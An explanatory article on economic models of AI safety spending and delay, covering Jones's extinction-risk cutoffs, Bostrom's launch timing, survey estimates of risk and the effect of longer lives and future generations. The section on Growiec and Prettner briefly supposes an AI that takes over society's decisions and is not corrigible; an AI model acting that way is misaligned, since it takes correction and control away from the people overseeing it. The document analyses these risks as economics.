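# Economic Models of AI Safety Investment: The Marginal Value of Safety Spending and the Option Value of Delay

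## The two decisions and the tools used to model them

Economic models of AI safety investment weigh the possible benefits of advanced artificial intelligence, chiefly faster economic growth and longer lives, against the chance that it causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Researchers call the probability of such a catastrophe existential risk, and P stands for it in the formulas. Most of these models date from the 2020s, but they use older methods. Some come from the economics of safety regulation, where officials must put a money value on a small risk of death, and others come from models of environmental catastrophe that go back to the 1970s.

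The two decisions modelled are how much to spend on making AI safer and how long to wait before building or deploying a stronger system. The letter s stands for the share of resources spent on safety. For a government, this is a share of national income. For a company that builds AI, it may be a share of compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run its systems.

Economists treat safety spending and delay together because both give up something now for a lower chance of catastrophe. Money spent on safety research can't be used for consumption, and delay postpones whatever the stronger system would have done for incomes or medicine. The two also overlap in practice, since a laboratory that moves chips from training to safety research is both spending on safety and slowing down. Delay may achieve little by itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026)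 models a laboratory dividing its compute and argues that extra time is valuable only if safety research turns it into protection.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, built a model for each decision. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he asks how much danger faster growth can justify. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he takes the development of AI as given and asks what share of income should go to reducing the danger. Both papers use the same small set of tools.

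### Utility and the ceiling on wealth

Comparing a richer life with a longer one requires a common scale. Economists use a utility function, u(c), which turns a person's yearly consumption c into a number for how good the year is. Curvature, γ, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The usual formula is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

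The constant ū is needed to compare life with death, whose utility Jones sets at zero. When γ is above 1, the second term of the formula is negative, so without a large enough positive ū, death would have a higher utility than life.

For example, if today's average consumption is 1 and ū is chosen so that a year of life today has a value of 6, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c when γ = 2 and 6 + log c when γ = 1.

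| Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Utility if γ = 1 | Utility if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.50 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.90 |
| 100 | 10.61 | 6.99 |
| Infinite | No limit | 7.00 |

With γ = 2, a tenfold rise in consumption provides nine tenths of the maximum gain from wealth. Unlimited consumption would raise the score from 6 to 7, while death would reduce it from 6 to 0, so greater wealth is a poor reason to risk death. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), the score has no upper limit, and a large enough rise in consumption can outweigh a high risk of death. The lower rows of the table are extrapolations far beyond known incomes, because nobody has observed how people with a hundred times today's consumption value further increases.

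### What a year of life, and a whole life, is worth

The 6 comes from data on how people trade money against danger. Economists define the value of a year of life relative to consumption as

v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. Dividing by it converts utility into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses the result as a multiple of the person's annual consumption. Jones values a year of American life at about $250,000 and takes annual consumption per person to be about $40,000, which gives a ratio of roughly 6. In the later paper, Jones puts consumption at $56,000 per person, which would give a ratio of about 4.5 with the same $250,000 value.

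When γ is 1 or more, v(c) rises with wealth, and it rises faster when γ is higher. If consumption doubles, the value of a year of life rises from 6 years' consumption to 6.7 when γ = 1, and to 13 when γ = 2. Rich people therefore have more to lose from a gamble on AI, in money terms, and less to gain, while the same gamble can look reasonable to someone poor.

The $250,000 figure is based on the value of a statistical life, which US government agencies put at about $10 million. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. Jones applies the same arithmetic to AI. Avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than the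 roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person each year.

That sum is a one-off amount set against the whole of a person's remaining life, so comparing it with a single year's income makes it look stranger than it is. It is also the value of removing the entire risk, which no safety budget is sure to do. The calculation takes a number that economists inferred from small risks, which people face separately, and applies it to a larger risk that everybody would face at once. It may well understate the loss, since it leaves out everyone not yet born.

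### Discounting

The costs and benefits of AI fall in different years, so economists compare them by discounting, which gives later years less weight. Jones uses a yearly discount factor of 0.99, so a benefit ten years away counts for about 90 percent (0.99^10) of the same benefit today, and one a century away counts for about 37 percent.

The discount rate ρ also determines the present value of a permanent benefit. A steady benefit of 1 per year is worth 1/ρ in total, which is 100 at a rate of 1 percent and 20 at 5 percent. Postponing a permanent benefit by a year therefore loses a fraction ρ of its value. For AI's benefits, that loss is 1 percent at the lower rate and 5 percent at the higher one, so a more patient planner, who uses a lower rate, is more willing to wait. In the simplest version of the growth model, however, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once,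 and ρ cancels out because it scales the gain and the loss equally.

### Hazard arithmetic

Danger that builds up over time needs its own bookkeeping. A hazard rate measures how likely the catastrophe is to strike at a given moment, per month or per year, provided that the world has escaped it so far. Modellers can add hazards together but not probabilities, since a catastrophe can only happen once. If the hazards over some period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe in that period is

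P = 1 − e^(−H).

In Gan's example, the hazard is 0.01 a month, so over a year H is 0.12 and P is about 11 percent. A probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386.

The formula matters most when risks are high. If safety research halves every hazard, a risk of 2 percent falls to almost exactly 1 percent. But a risk of 75 percent falls only to 50 percent, because H drops from 1.386 to 0.693, and a second halving brings the risk to 29 percent. Modellers also distinguish state hazard, which accrues for as long as a system exists, from step hazard, which comes with each advance in capability, because slowing down affects the two differently.

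### Reasoning about the last unit

Economists use "marginal" to mean "of the last unit", and they settle both decisions by comparing the value of that unit with its cost. In a country of 100 million people that values each life at $10 million, cutting the chance that everyone dies by one in a million is worth $1 billion. If the first billion dollars of safety research cuts the risk by 20 in a million, and each further billion achieves half as much as the one before, then the fifth billion cuts it by 1.25 in a million, which is worth $1.25 billion. The sixth cuts it by about 0.6 in a million, which is worth only about $0.6 billion. The country should therefore stop at five, even though all six together would buy protection worth $39 billion.

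The general rule is the first-order condition, which is to spend until the benefit of the last dollar equals its cost. In Jones's spending model, the cost is the enjoyment that dollar would have bought today, and the benefit is the fall in P multiplied by the discounted value of the life still to come. The same rule applies to waiting, with months or years in place of dollars. Another month of delay means losing a month of AI's benefits but lowers the risk, and the best date is when the value of the lower risk equals the value of the lost benefits. The growth model applies the rule in reverse, to running a dangerous AI for longer. Each additional year adds growth g and brings an expected loss equal to the hazard rate times v(c). With growth of 10 percent a year and v(c) at 6, another year is worthwhile only if the hazard rate is below about 1.7 percent a year.

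The rule does not apply if even the first dollar or month costs more than it saves, since the right amount may then be zero. It also assumes that returns diminish. If the early months of a pause only lay groundwork, each can look worthless on its own even though a full year would be worthwhile.

### Two reasons for waiting

People who favour delay often treat two benefits as one: safety progress, as researchers use the time to make the system less dangerous, and learning, as evidence arrives about how dangerous it already is.

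Suppose that a new system carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and a year of research would lower that to 6 percent. The research reduces the risk by four percentage points even if the company was always going to release the system. Now suppose that the system is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 20 percent risk, and a year of testing would show which. The average risk is again 10 percent, but the testing doesn't make the system any safer. It is valuable only because the company can refuse to release the system after a bad result. Economists call the value of that freedom option value. A company that would release the system whatever the tests showed gains nothing from waiting for the results.

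Gan sorts the literature along these lines. Binder and the philosopher Nick Bostrom each model the trade-off between the safety gained by waiting and the exposure that continues meanwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman, and separately Joshua Gans, study how quickly to adopt a technology while society learns about its harms. The two reasons for delay also call for different policies. If laboratories use all their chips to serve customers during a pause, the pause yields no safety progress, though outside testers might still learn something from it. An objection to one reason also may not apply to the other. For example, the claim that nobody can learn about a system's dangers before building it is an argument against waiting for evidence, but not against using the time for research.

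### Estimates of the risk

These calculations all need a value for P. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, using three wordings of the extinction question for different groups. Their paper also reports a 2022 study that included superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction. The newest panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was asked about a lesser disaster, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

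| Who answered, and when | Outcome caused by AI | Median answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, if progress to 2030 is slow | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
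| AI experts, May–June 2026, if progress to 2030 is rapid | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |

Researchers' answers vary widely, which the median alone does not show. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the answers of the 1,321 researchers who had responded to one of the 2023 wordings. The middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. This gap matters to modellers because expected losses are proportional to P. A planner who gives every respondent equal weight should therefore use the mean, and would value safety about three times as highly as one who uses the median. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10 percent, but those answers probably reflect published polls.

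Individuals who speak publicly tend to give higher estimates. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and about 20 percent from Elon Musk. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Karanam, however, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, interprets a University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers as a sign that they are not concerned about this threat.

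Experts on the 2026 panel gave a figure five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress, a difference that an average hides. P may therefore depend on the decision that the models are meant to inform. The benefit of a deliberate delay may be smaller than the whole gap, since a world in which progress happens to be slow may differ from one in which people chose to wait.

Each model takes P as an input rather than estimating it, and the values used differ widely. For the growth model, Jones tries hazards of 1 and 2 percent a year and calls them "completely made up". For the spending model, Jones starts from a one-time risk of 1 percent, well below the survey medians. Gan takes 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results therefore show how much spending or delay is worthwhile at an assumed level of risk. A modeller can also solve for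 the cutoff risk, the largest one-time P at which deploying AI is still better than going without it.

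## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

In Jones's growth model, society must choose how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Jones circulated the model as a working paper in 2023, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. The model contains no safety research and gives no reason to wait, but Jones and others added both later.

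### When to switch the AI off

Let h be the yearly hazard rate while the AI runs, and T the number of years it runs. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at rate g, it ends at c = e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT). In the simple version all of this happens at once and survivors consume c forever, so the planner chooses T to maximise

e^(−hT) × u(c).

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption at rate g, which adds g × c × u′(c) to the survivors' utility. It also brings a hazard h of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, and dividing both by h × c × u′(c) gives the stopping rule:

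v(c) = g/h.

The left side, the value of a year of life, rises as people get richer, while the right side stays the same. Each year of growth therefore makes the next year's gamble less attractive.

Jones sets g at 10 percent, five times the American economy's growth rate over the past 150 years, to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With a hazard of 1 percent a year, g/h is 10, and v(c) today is 6. Under log utility the planner runs the AI until 6 + ln c = 10. Consumption must then grow by a factor of about 55 (ln c = 4), which takes 40 years. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2 the condition is 7c − 1 = 10, which holds once consumption has risen by 57 percent.

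| Curvature | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly hazard is 2 percent, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never turns the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. Under log utility, the best running time falls from 40 years at a 1 percent hazard to just under seven years at 1.5 percent and zero at 2 percent. Nobody can estimate the hazard precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

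The one-in-three gamble also raises expected utility by less than a 55-fold rise in consumption suggests. A two-thirds chance of a utility of 10 has an expected value of 6.7, compared with a certain 6 for leaving the AI off. With γ = 2, the best gamble available raises expected utility only from 6 to 6.08.

Under log utility, the planner accepts more total extinction risk when the AI is safer, because the planner runs it for longer. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a year, the planner runs the AI for 140 years, until consumption is more than a million times today's, and accepts a 50 percent chance of extinction. As the hazard approaches zero, the total risk accepted approaches 63 percent. With γ = 2, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent.

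### The largest one-time risk worth taking

The yearly hazard is hard to estimate, so Jones also builds a version of the model that doesn't need it. Society either adopts the AI permanently or does without it. Adoption carries a one-time risk P of immediate extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and this time the growth arrives gradually. The planner discounts the future at an effective rate of 2 percent a year, made up of 1 percent for impatience (net of births) and 1 percent for the chance that a person dies in any given year.

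Let W(g) be the discounted value of a future in which consumption grows at rate g. Adoption is worthwhile if (1 − P) × W(10%) is greater than W(2%), so the cutoff risk is

P* = 1 − W(2%)/W(10%).

With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. A constant 7 has a present value of 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall, 1/c, shrinks as consumption grows and has a present value of 1/(0.02 + g), which is 25 at ordinary growth and 8.3 at AI growth. The future is therefore worth 325 with ordinary growth and 341.7 with AI growth, so the cutoff is 4.9 percent.

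Some researchers expect AI to produce a singularity, in which machines improve technology so quickly that consumption becomes infinite in finite time. When γ = 2, utility has an upper bound, so infinite consumption only closes the remaining gap to that bound. The future is then worth 350, and the cutoff rises to 7.1 percent. Growth of 10 percent captures two thirds of the gain from infinite wealth, which is why Jones calls such growth "just as good as a singularity" in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR).

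| Curvature | Cutoff risk if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff risk if AI brings a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1 or below, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses γ above 1. The table's 93.4 percent at γ = 1.01 isn't much easier to believe. Utility does have a ceiling in that case, 106 compared with 6 today, but consumption would have to grow by a factor of 2^100, a number with 31 digits, to close half the gap.

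The cutoffs for γ = 2 and 3 are low enough for the disagreement among experts to matter. The median estimate of 5 percent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is almost exactly the cutoff for 10 percent growth at γ = 2, while the mean of 16 percent is more than three times as high. The blog post *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* puts the measured value of γ at around 1.5, which gives a cutoff of about 10 percent in Jones's formula. In slides from August 2025, Jones summarised his results with lower cutoffs, of 2 percent or less for both γ = 2 and γ = 3. All these cutoffs count only gains in consumption, and Jones finds much higher ones if AI also lengthens lives.

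A cutoff of this kind applies to one decision. The blog post considers what would happen to a society that used such cutoffs at several turning points. Ten gambles, each with a 4.9 percent chance of extinction, carry a combined chance of 39 percent. Laboratories release new systems several times a year, so a planner would need a limit on the total risk from the whole series.

### Growth that would happen anyway

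In the simple version, growth stops when the AI is turned off, so the choice is between dangerous growth and none. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. With 10 percent AI growth, a 1 percent annual hazard and curvature just above 1, the optimal running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31 percent to 14 percent. At higher curvature, the optimal choice is never to run the AI.

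The log case shows why. If g₀ is growth without AI and ρ the discount rate, the stopping rule becomes

6 + ln c + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/h.

The ratio on the right falls from 10 to 8 because the AI adds only eight percentage points of growth. The left side gains a new term, g₀/ρ, because extinction now destroys a future in which people would have grown richer without AI. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the term is 0.4, which leaves ln c = 1.6 and a running time of 16 years, close to Houlden's result. Higher curvature strengthens the effect, since ordinary growth would bring people most of the way to the utility ceiling without the risk from AI.

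Houlden finds that the correction is modest when AI growth is much faster than 10 percent. It also does not change the cutoffs for one-time risk, where Jones already assumes ordinary growth of 2 percent.

### Catastrophes that come later

Jones has the danger arrive all at once, when society adopts the AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, argue that an AI could serve people well for decades and then destroy them. They split the risk into four steps. With probability p₁, AI arrives that can do every economically valuable task better than people. With probability p₂ it takes over society's main decisions, and with probability p₃ its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, there remains a probability p₄ that the AI is not corrigible, meaning that nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change or a mistake comes to light. The total is

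P = p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄].

Setting all four at 50 percent gives a P of 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner assume that slow human decisions would hold the economy back without the takeover, so the takeover affects growth as well as danger. Their planner cannot choose explosive growth with people still in charge, so the trade-off may turn out to be less stark than in their model.

Their main case assumes that the takeover raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, with a discount rate of 3 percent and a γ of 1.5. They then calculate how much of each kind of risk the planner would accept.

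| Form of the danger | Develop the AI if γ = 1.5 | Develop the AI if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a known date | Only if it comes at least 196 years after takeover | Only if it comes at least 42 years after takeover |
| One-time risk at takeover | Only if the risk is below 0.28% | Only if the risk is below 45% |
| 0.003% risk at takeover, plus a chance of extinction 50 years later | Only if the later chance is below 1.2% | Always |
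| Hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never | Only if it rises very slowly |

Growiec and Prettner agree with Jones that curvature matters most, but their 0.28 percent cutoff for a one-time risk is far below his cutoffs, even though they assume much faster growth. The gap comes mainly from how they value life. Jones values a year of life at six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption is at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume 47,000 times that amount, as if a person could live on a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's value of six and everything else unchanged, their cutoff rises to about 16 percent, and the earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years from now to 63.

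The 0.28 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to policy. The point about timing is more reliable, because a planner who checks only the danger at launch will miss hazards that build up afterwards.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up for safety. Under log utility, removing a 10 percent risk of extinction at takeover is worth giving up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever. In an economy growing at 30 percent a year, that sacrifice means reaching each level of consumption about seven years later. They conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, though the 87.5 percent is the value of removing the whole risk, not a recommended budget.

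### Where the answers are weakest

Raising γ, the curvature of utility, from 1.01 to 2 lowers Jones's cutoff for acceptable extinction risk from 35 percent to 4.9 percent, but nobody has observed this curvature at the incomes that AI might bring. The formula also uses γ both for how people spread consumption over their lives and for how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner caution that these may have little to do with each other.

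With γ = 2, utility reaches zero at one seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, and is negative below that. Applied to everyone, the formula would imply that a large part of the world's population has lives worse than death. Because it is so wrong at incomes people have today, it deserves little trust at a hundred times average American consumption.

AI may also raise the ceiling itself. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's argument that unlimited wealth buys a better life today than it would have a thousand years ago, because it can buy medicines and machines that did not exist then. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 would more than double, from 7.1 to about 16 percent. The γ = 2 planner's caution thus depends on the assumption that AI will only give people more of what they already have, which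 seems doubtful for a technology whose main promise is invention.

Even if economists agreed on an average γ, the people making the decision might not share it. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

The danger may also come before the growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth speeds up only after AI has automated the vast majority of the tasks that hold production back, while a single superhuman skill, such as hacking, could do great harm much sooner. Then g/h would be low in the early years, perhaps below 6, and a planner who applied the stopping rule year by year would never start. Starting might still be right if the later growth were large enough, but society would have to accept years of danger for little immediate benefit.

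The model leaves out any way to make the AI safer, which is its largest omission. Jones acknowledges that safety investment may lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further before applying the cutoff. The simple version of the model gives an idea of how much safety research could be worth. At a hazard of 2 percent a year, the planner leaves the AI off and utility stays at 6. If research halved the hazard to 1 percent, the planner would run the AI, and expected utility would rise to 6.7 under log utility or 6.08 with γ = 2. The first gain is equivalent to doubling everyone's consumption forever, and the second to raising it permanently by about 9 percent.

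## Longer lives, future generations and the size of the stake

Jones's low cutoffs at γ = 2 and γ = 3 apply to an AI that makes people richer but does nothing for their health. An AI that could raise growth to 10 percent a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. When Jones adds that possibility to the model, the planner accepts an extinction risk of more than one in four, even at γ = 3.

### Lives saved against lives risked

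Jones supposes that AI cuts each person's yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| Curvature | Cutoff risk with 10% growth only | With 10% growth and half the deaths | With a singularity and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Half of the planner's 2 percent discount rate reflects the chance of dying, so halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5 percent. A constant yearly utility u then has a present value of u/0.015 instead of u/0.02. Leaving aside any change in consumption, the cutoff risk is

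P* = 1 − (u/0.02)/(u/0.015) = 25 percent.

The u cancels, and the curvature γ drops out too because it affects only how u responds to consumption. At γ = 2, halving mortality without extra growth gives a cutoff of 25.8 percent. Also raising growth from 2 to 10 percent adds only about three percentage points.

Jones describes lower mortality and existential risk as being "in the same units". October slides titled *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) put it more bluntly: "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." If m is the ordinary death rate and h the yearly hazard from AI, a person survives T years with probability e^(−(h+m)T), so only the sum of the two rates matters. If an AI adds half a percentage point to h and takes half a point off m, people get faster growth with no change in their odds of survival.

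As Jones acknowledges, the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's odds of dying are the same. This is the model's weak point, since many people think extinction is much worse. A planner who agreed would set a lower cutoff.

The assumed health gain is also larger than it sounds. In the model, a person of 90 is no more likely to die this year than a person of 20, so halving the death rate doubles life expectancy. In real populations, the adult death rate doubles with roughly every eight years of age, a pattern called Gompertz's law. Halving the rate at every age would make a person of 60 about as safe as a person of 52 is now. It would add about eight years to life, compared with a hundred in the model. Jones's cutoffs of 25 to 30 percent therefore require an AI that slows ageing; curing half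 of today's fatal diseases would not be nearly enough.

### Launch now or never

A simpler test counts only years of life, not consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter. He compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately with never launching it.

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. With a constant death rate m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is in each case. Without a launch, people can expect q₀/m₀ in quality-adjusted years. With one, they can expect (1 − P) × q₁/m₁, since a failed launch kills everyone immediately. Launching is therefore better if

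P < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. He also assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That rate, about 0.07 percent a year, gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If life is no better than before, the cutoff is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 percent.

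The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. It would rise to two thirds if life also became twice as good, and to 93 percent if it became ten times as good. Halving death rates in a population that ages normally would add about eight years, for a cutoff of 17 percent.

The basic test also counts the thousandth year of life as much as the coming year. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so extra years probably lose value as they accumulate. Bostrom draws on estimates from health economics in which the value of x years is proportional to x raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85, and uses 0.74 as the middle case. Doubling the remaining years then multiplies their value by only 1.67, less than the doubling in value needed to justify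 the coin toss.

Discounting matters more. At a discount rate ρ, a life with death rate m is worth 1/(m + ρ) years. With ρ at 3 percent, Bostrom's medium rate, 40 years of life expectancy are worth 18 years today and 1,400 years are worth only 33. The prize shrinks from 35 times the stake to 1.8 times. Applying both adjustments to the launch-or-never test, with no change in the quality of life, gives these cutoffs:

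| How future years count | Cutoff if launch brings 1,400 years | Cutoff if launch brings 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 97% | 33% |
| Extra years count for less (power of 0.74) | 93% | 26% |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 15% |
| Both | 35% | 11% |

The 44 percent cutoff in the third row would rise to 69 percent if the discount rate were 1 percent, and to 72 percent if the rate stayed at 3 percent but life after launch were twice as good. Nobody has measured how people value their eighth century of life, so the power of 0.74 is as much an extrapolation as the value of a hundredfold rise in consumption.

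A cutoff for choosing between launching now and never launching is also a weak guide to whether society should launch now or in five years. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, many of the best delays are months or a few years long.

### Why the old and the sick should prefer earlier dates

Remaining life expectancy varies widely around the average of 40 years. Suppose that one person can expect to live another 5 years and another person 60, each with a constant death rate. With a 3 percent discount rate and no change in the quality of life, the first should accept a launch risk of up to 87 percent and the second up to 34 percent. If society waited ten years for a safer system, the first would have a 14 percent chance of living to see it and the second 85 percent.

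Bostrom adds that people whose lives are poor or painful have less to lose and more to gain. He combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the worse-off are mostly people who should want an early launch, giving their interests extra weight makes the best launch date earlier. Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so the age difference does not reverse the argument.

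A prioritarian must also decide whether old people count as badly off. They do if the measure is how many years a person has left, but if it is how many they have already lived, the young are worse off and their interest in waiting gets more weight. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let the person who takes it live to 50. The 10-year-old has lived fewer years but doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to the drug.

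Superintelligence should arrive much later on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that life beyond about 70 adds little. Superintelligence would then offer less, and its risks would fall mainly on young people, who still have the years before 70 to lose. Bostrom replies that old age seems to have little value today because it brings illness and loneliness, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have, but the patients were not asked whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

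The prioritarian argument assumes that the poor and the old would receive the treatments. If rejuvenation stayed expensive for decades, many of them would share the risk of the launch without living to benefit from it. Bostrom sets aside the question of who gains most from superintelligence.

### How soon death rates could fall

Jones and Bostrom assume a health gain rather than estimating one from clinical data. Jones halves the death rate, and Bostrom uses the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Forecasts of how quickly AI will bring change differ widely. In a 2024 essay that the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses in *Full speed ahead!*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei envisaged AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. Jones expects AI to change the world more than the internet did but warns that it may take longer than people think, since electricity and computers took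 about 50 years to transform the economy. Clinical trials may well be one of the bottlenecks that hold growth back in Jones's account, since a computer can propose a drug in a day, but showing that the drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes far longer.

Similarly, Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, because many new treatments must go through long trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. Superintelligence would face some of the same delays, at least at first, but he assumes in his basic test that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds.

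How much a lag lowers the cutoff depends on how much the planner discounts the future. Suppose an AI halves the death rate in Jones's model, but only some years after society accepts the one-time risk. If consumption doesn't change, the cutoff falls from 25 percent to 21 percent with a ten-year lag and to 18 percent with a twenty-year lag. In Bostrom's undiscounted test, a twenty-year lag lowers the cutoff only from 97 to 95 percent, because the people who survive the wait still gain more than a thousand years. With a 3 percent discount rate, the same lag lowers the cutoff from 44 to 21 percent.

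Medical progress without superintelligence also weakens the case for launching, because it improves the alternative. If ordinary research, perhaps with the help of narrower AI, would halve death rates within 50 years, the 25 percent cutoff in Jones's model falls to 16 percent. If it would take only 20 years, the cutoff falls to 8 percent. Likewise, in Bostrom's formula, as m₀ approaches m₁, longer life stops being a reason to launch and only a better quality of life remains.

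Bostrom accepts this and notes that the breakthrough need not have happened yet. If people could confidently expect effective anti-ageing treatment within five years, they could reasonably wait decades for a safer superintelligence, because most of them would live to see it. He works through cases in which death rates fall before launch but never estimates how likely they are. This is a serious omission, because a good chance of such a breakthrough would be one of the strongest reasons for people alive today to wait.

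### Counting the people who come later

Adding future generations to the model can raise or lower the cutoff. To give them more weight, Jones lowers the planner's discount rate, which is the rate of impatience plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Births reduce the discount rate because the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive, so a growing population makes later years count for more. The lowered discount rate is 0.55 percent a year at today's death rate and 0.05 percent if the death rate is halved.

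| AI brings a singularity, γ = 2 | Cutoff with ordinary discounting | Cutoff with less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate unchanged | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Death rate halved | 30.4% | 91.2% |

If AI only makes people richer, a longer view makes the planner more cautious, because extinction destroys more. If AI also lengthens lives, every later generation gains, and the planner would accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. A constant annual benefit is worth 1/0.0055, or 182, years of that benefit at the higher discount rate and 2,000 years at the lower one, so for the mortality gain alone the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 91 percent.

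Because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster forever. To remove that effect, he also checks the result in a model where N people are born every year, each lives L years, and the planner doesn't discount. Yearly welfare is N × L × u, where u is each person's utility per year. Doubling L doubles welfare, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent in exchange for doubling lifespans.

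Both results depend on the assumption that humanity will never halve its death rate without this AI, which is strange for a future that lasts thousands of years. If ordinary medicine would halve the death rate in 50 years, the 91 percent cutoff falls to about 22 percent. A planner who cares about the distant future should mostly ask whether AI changes what humanity can eventually achieve, because getting a gain 50 years early is a small benefit compared with everything extinction would destroy.

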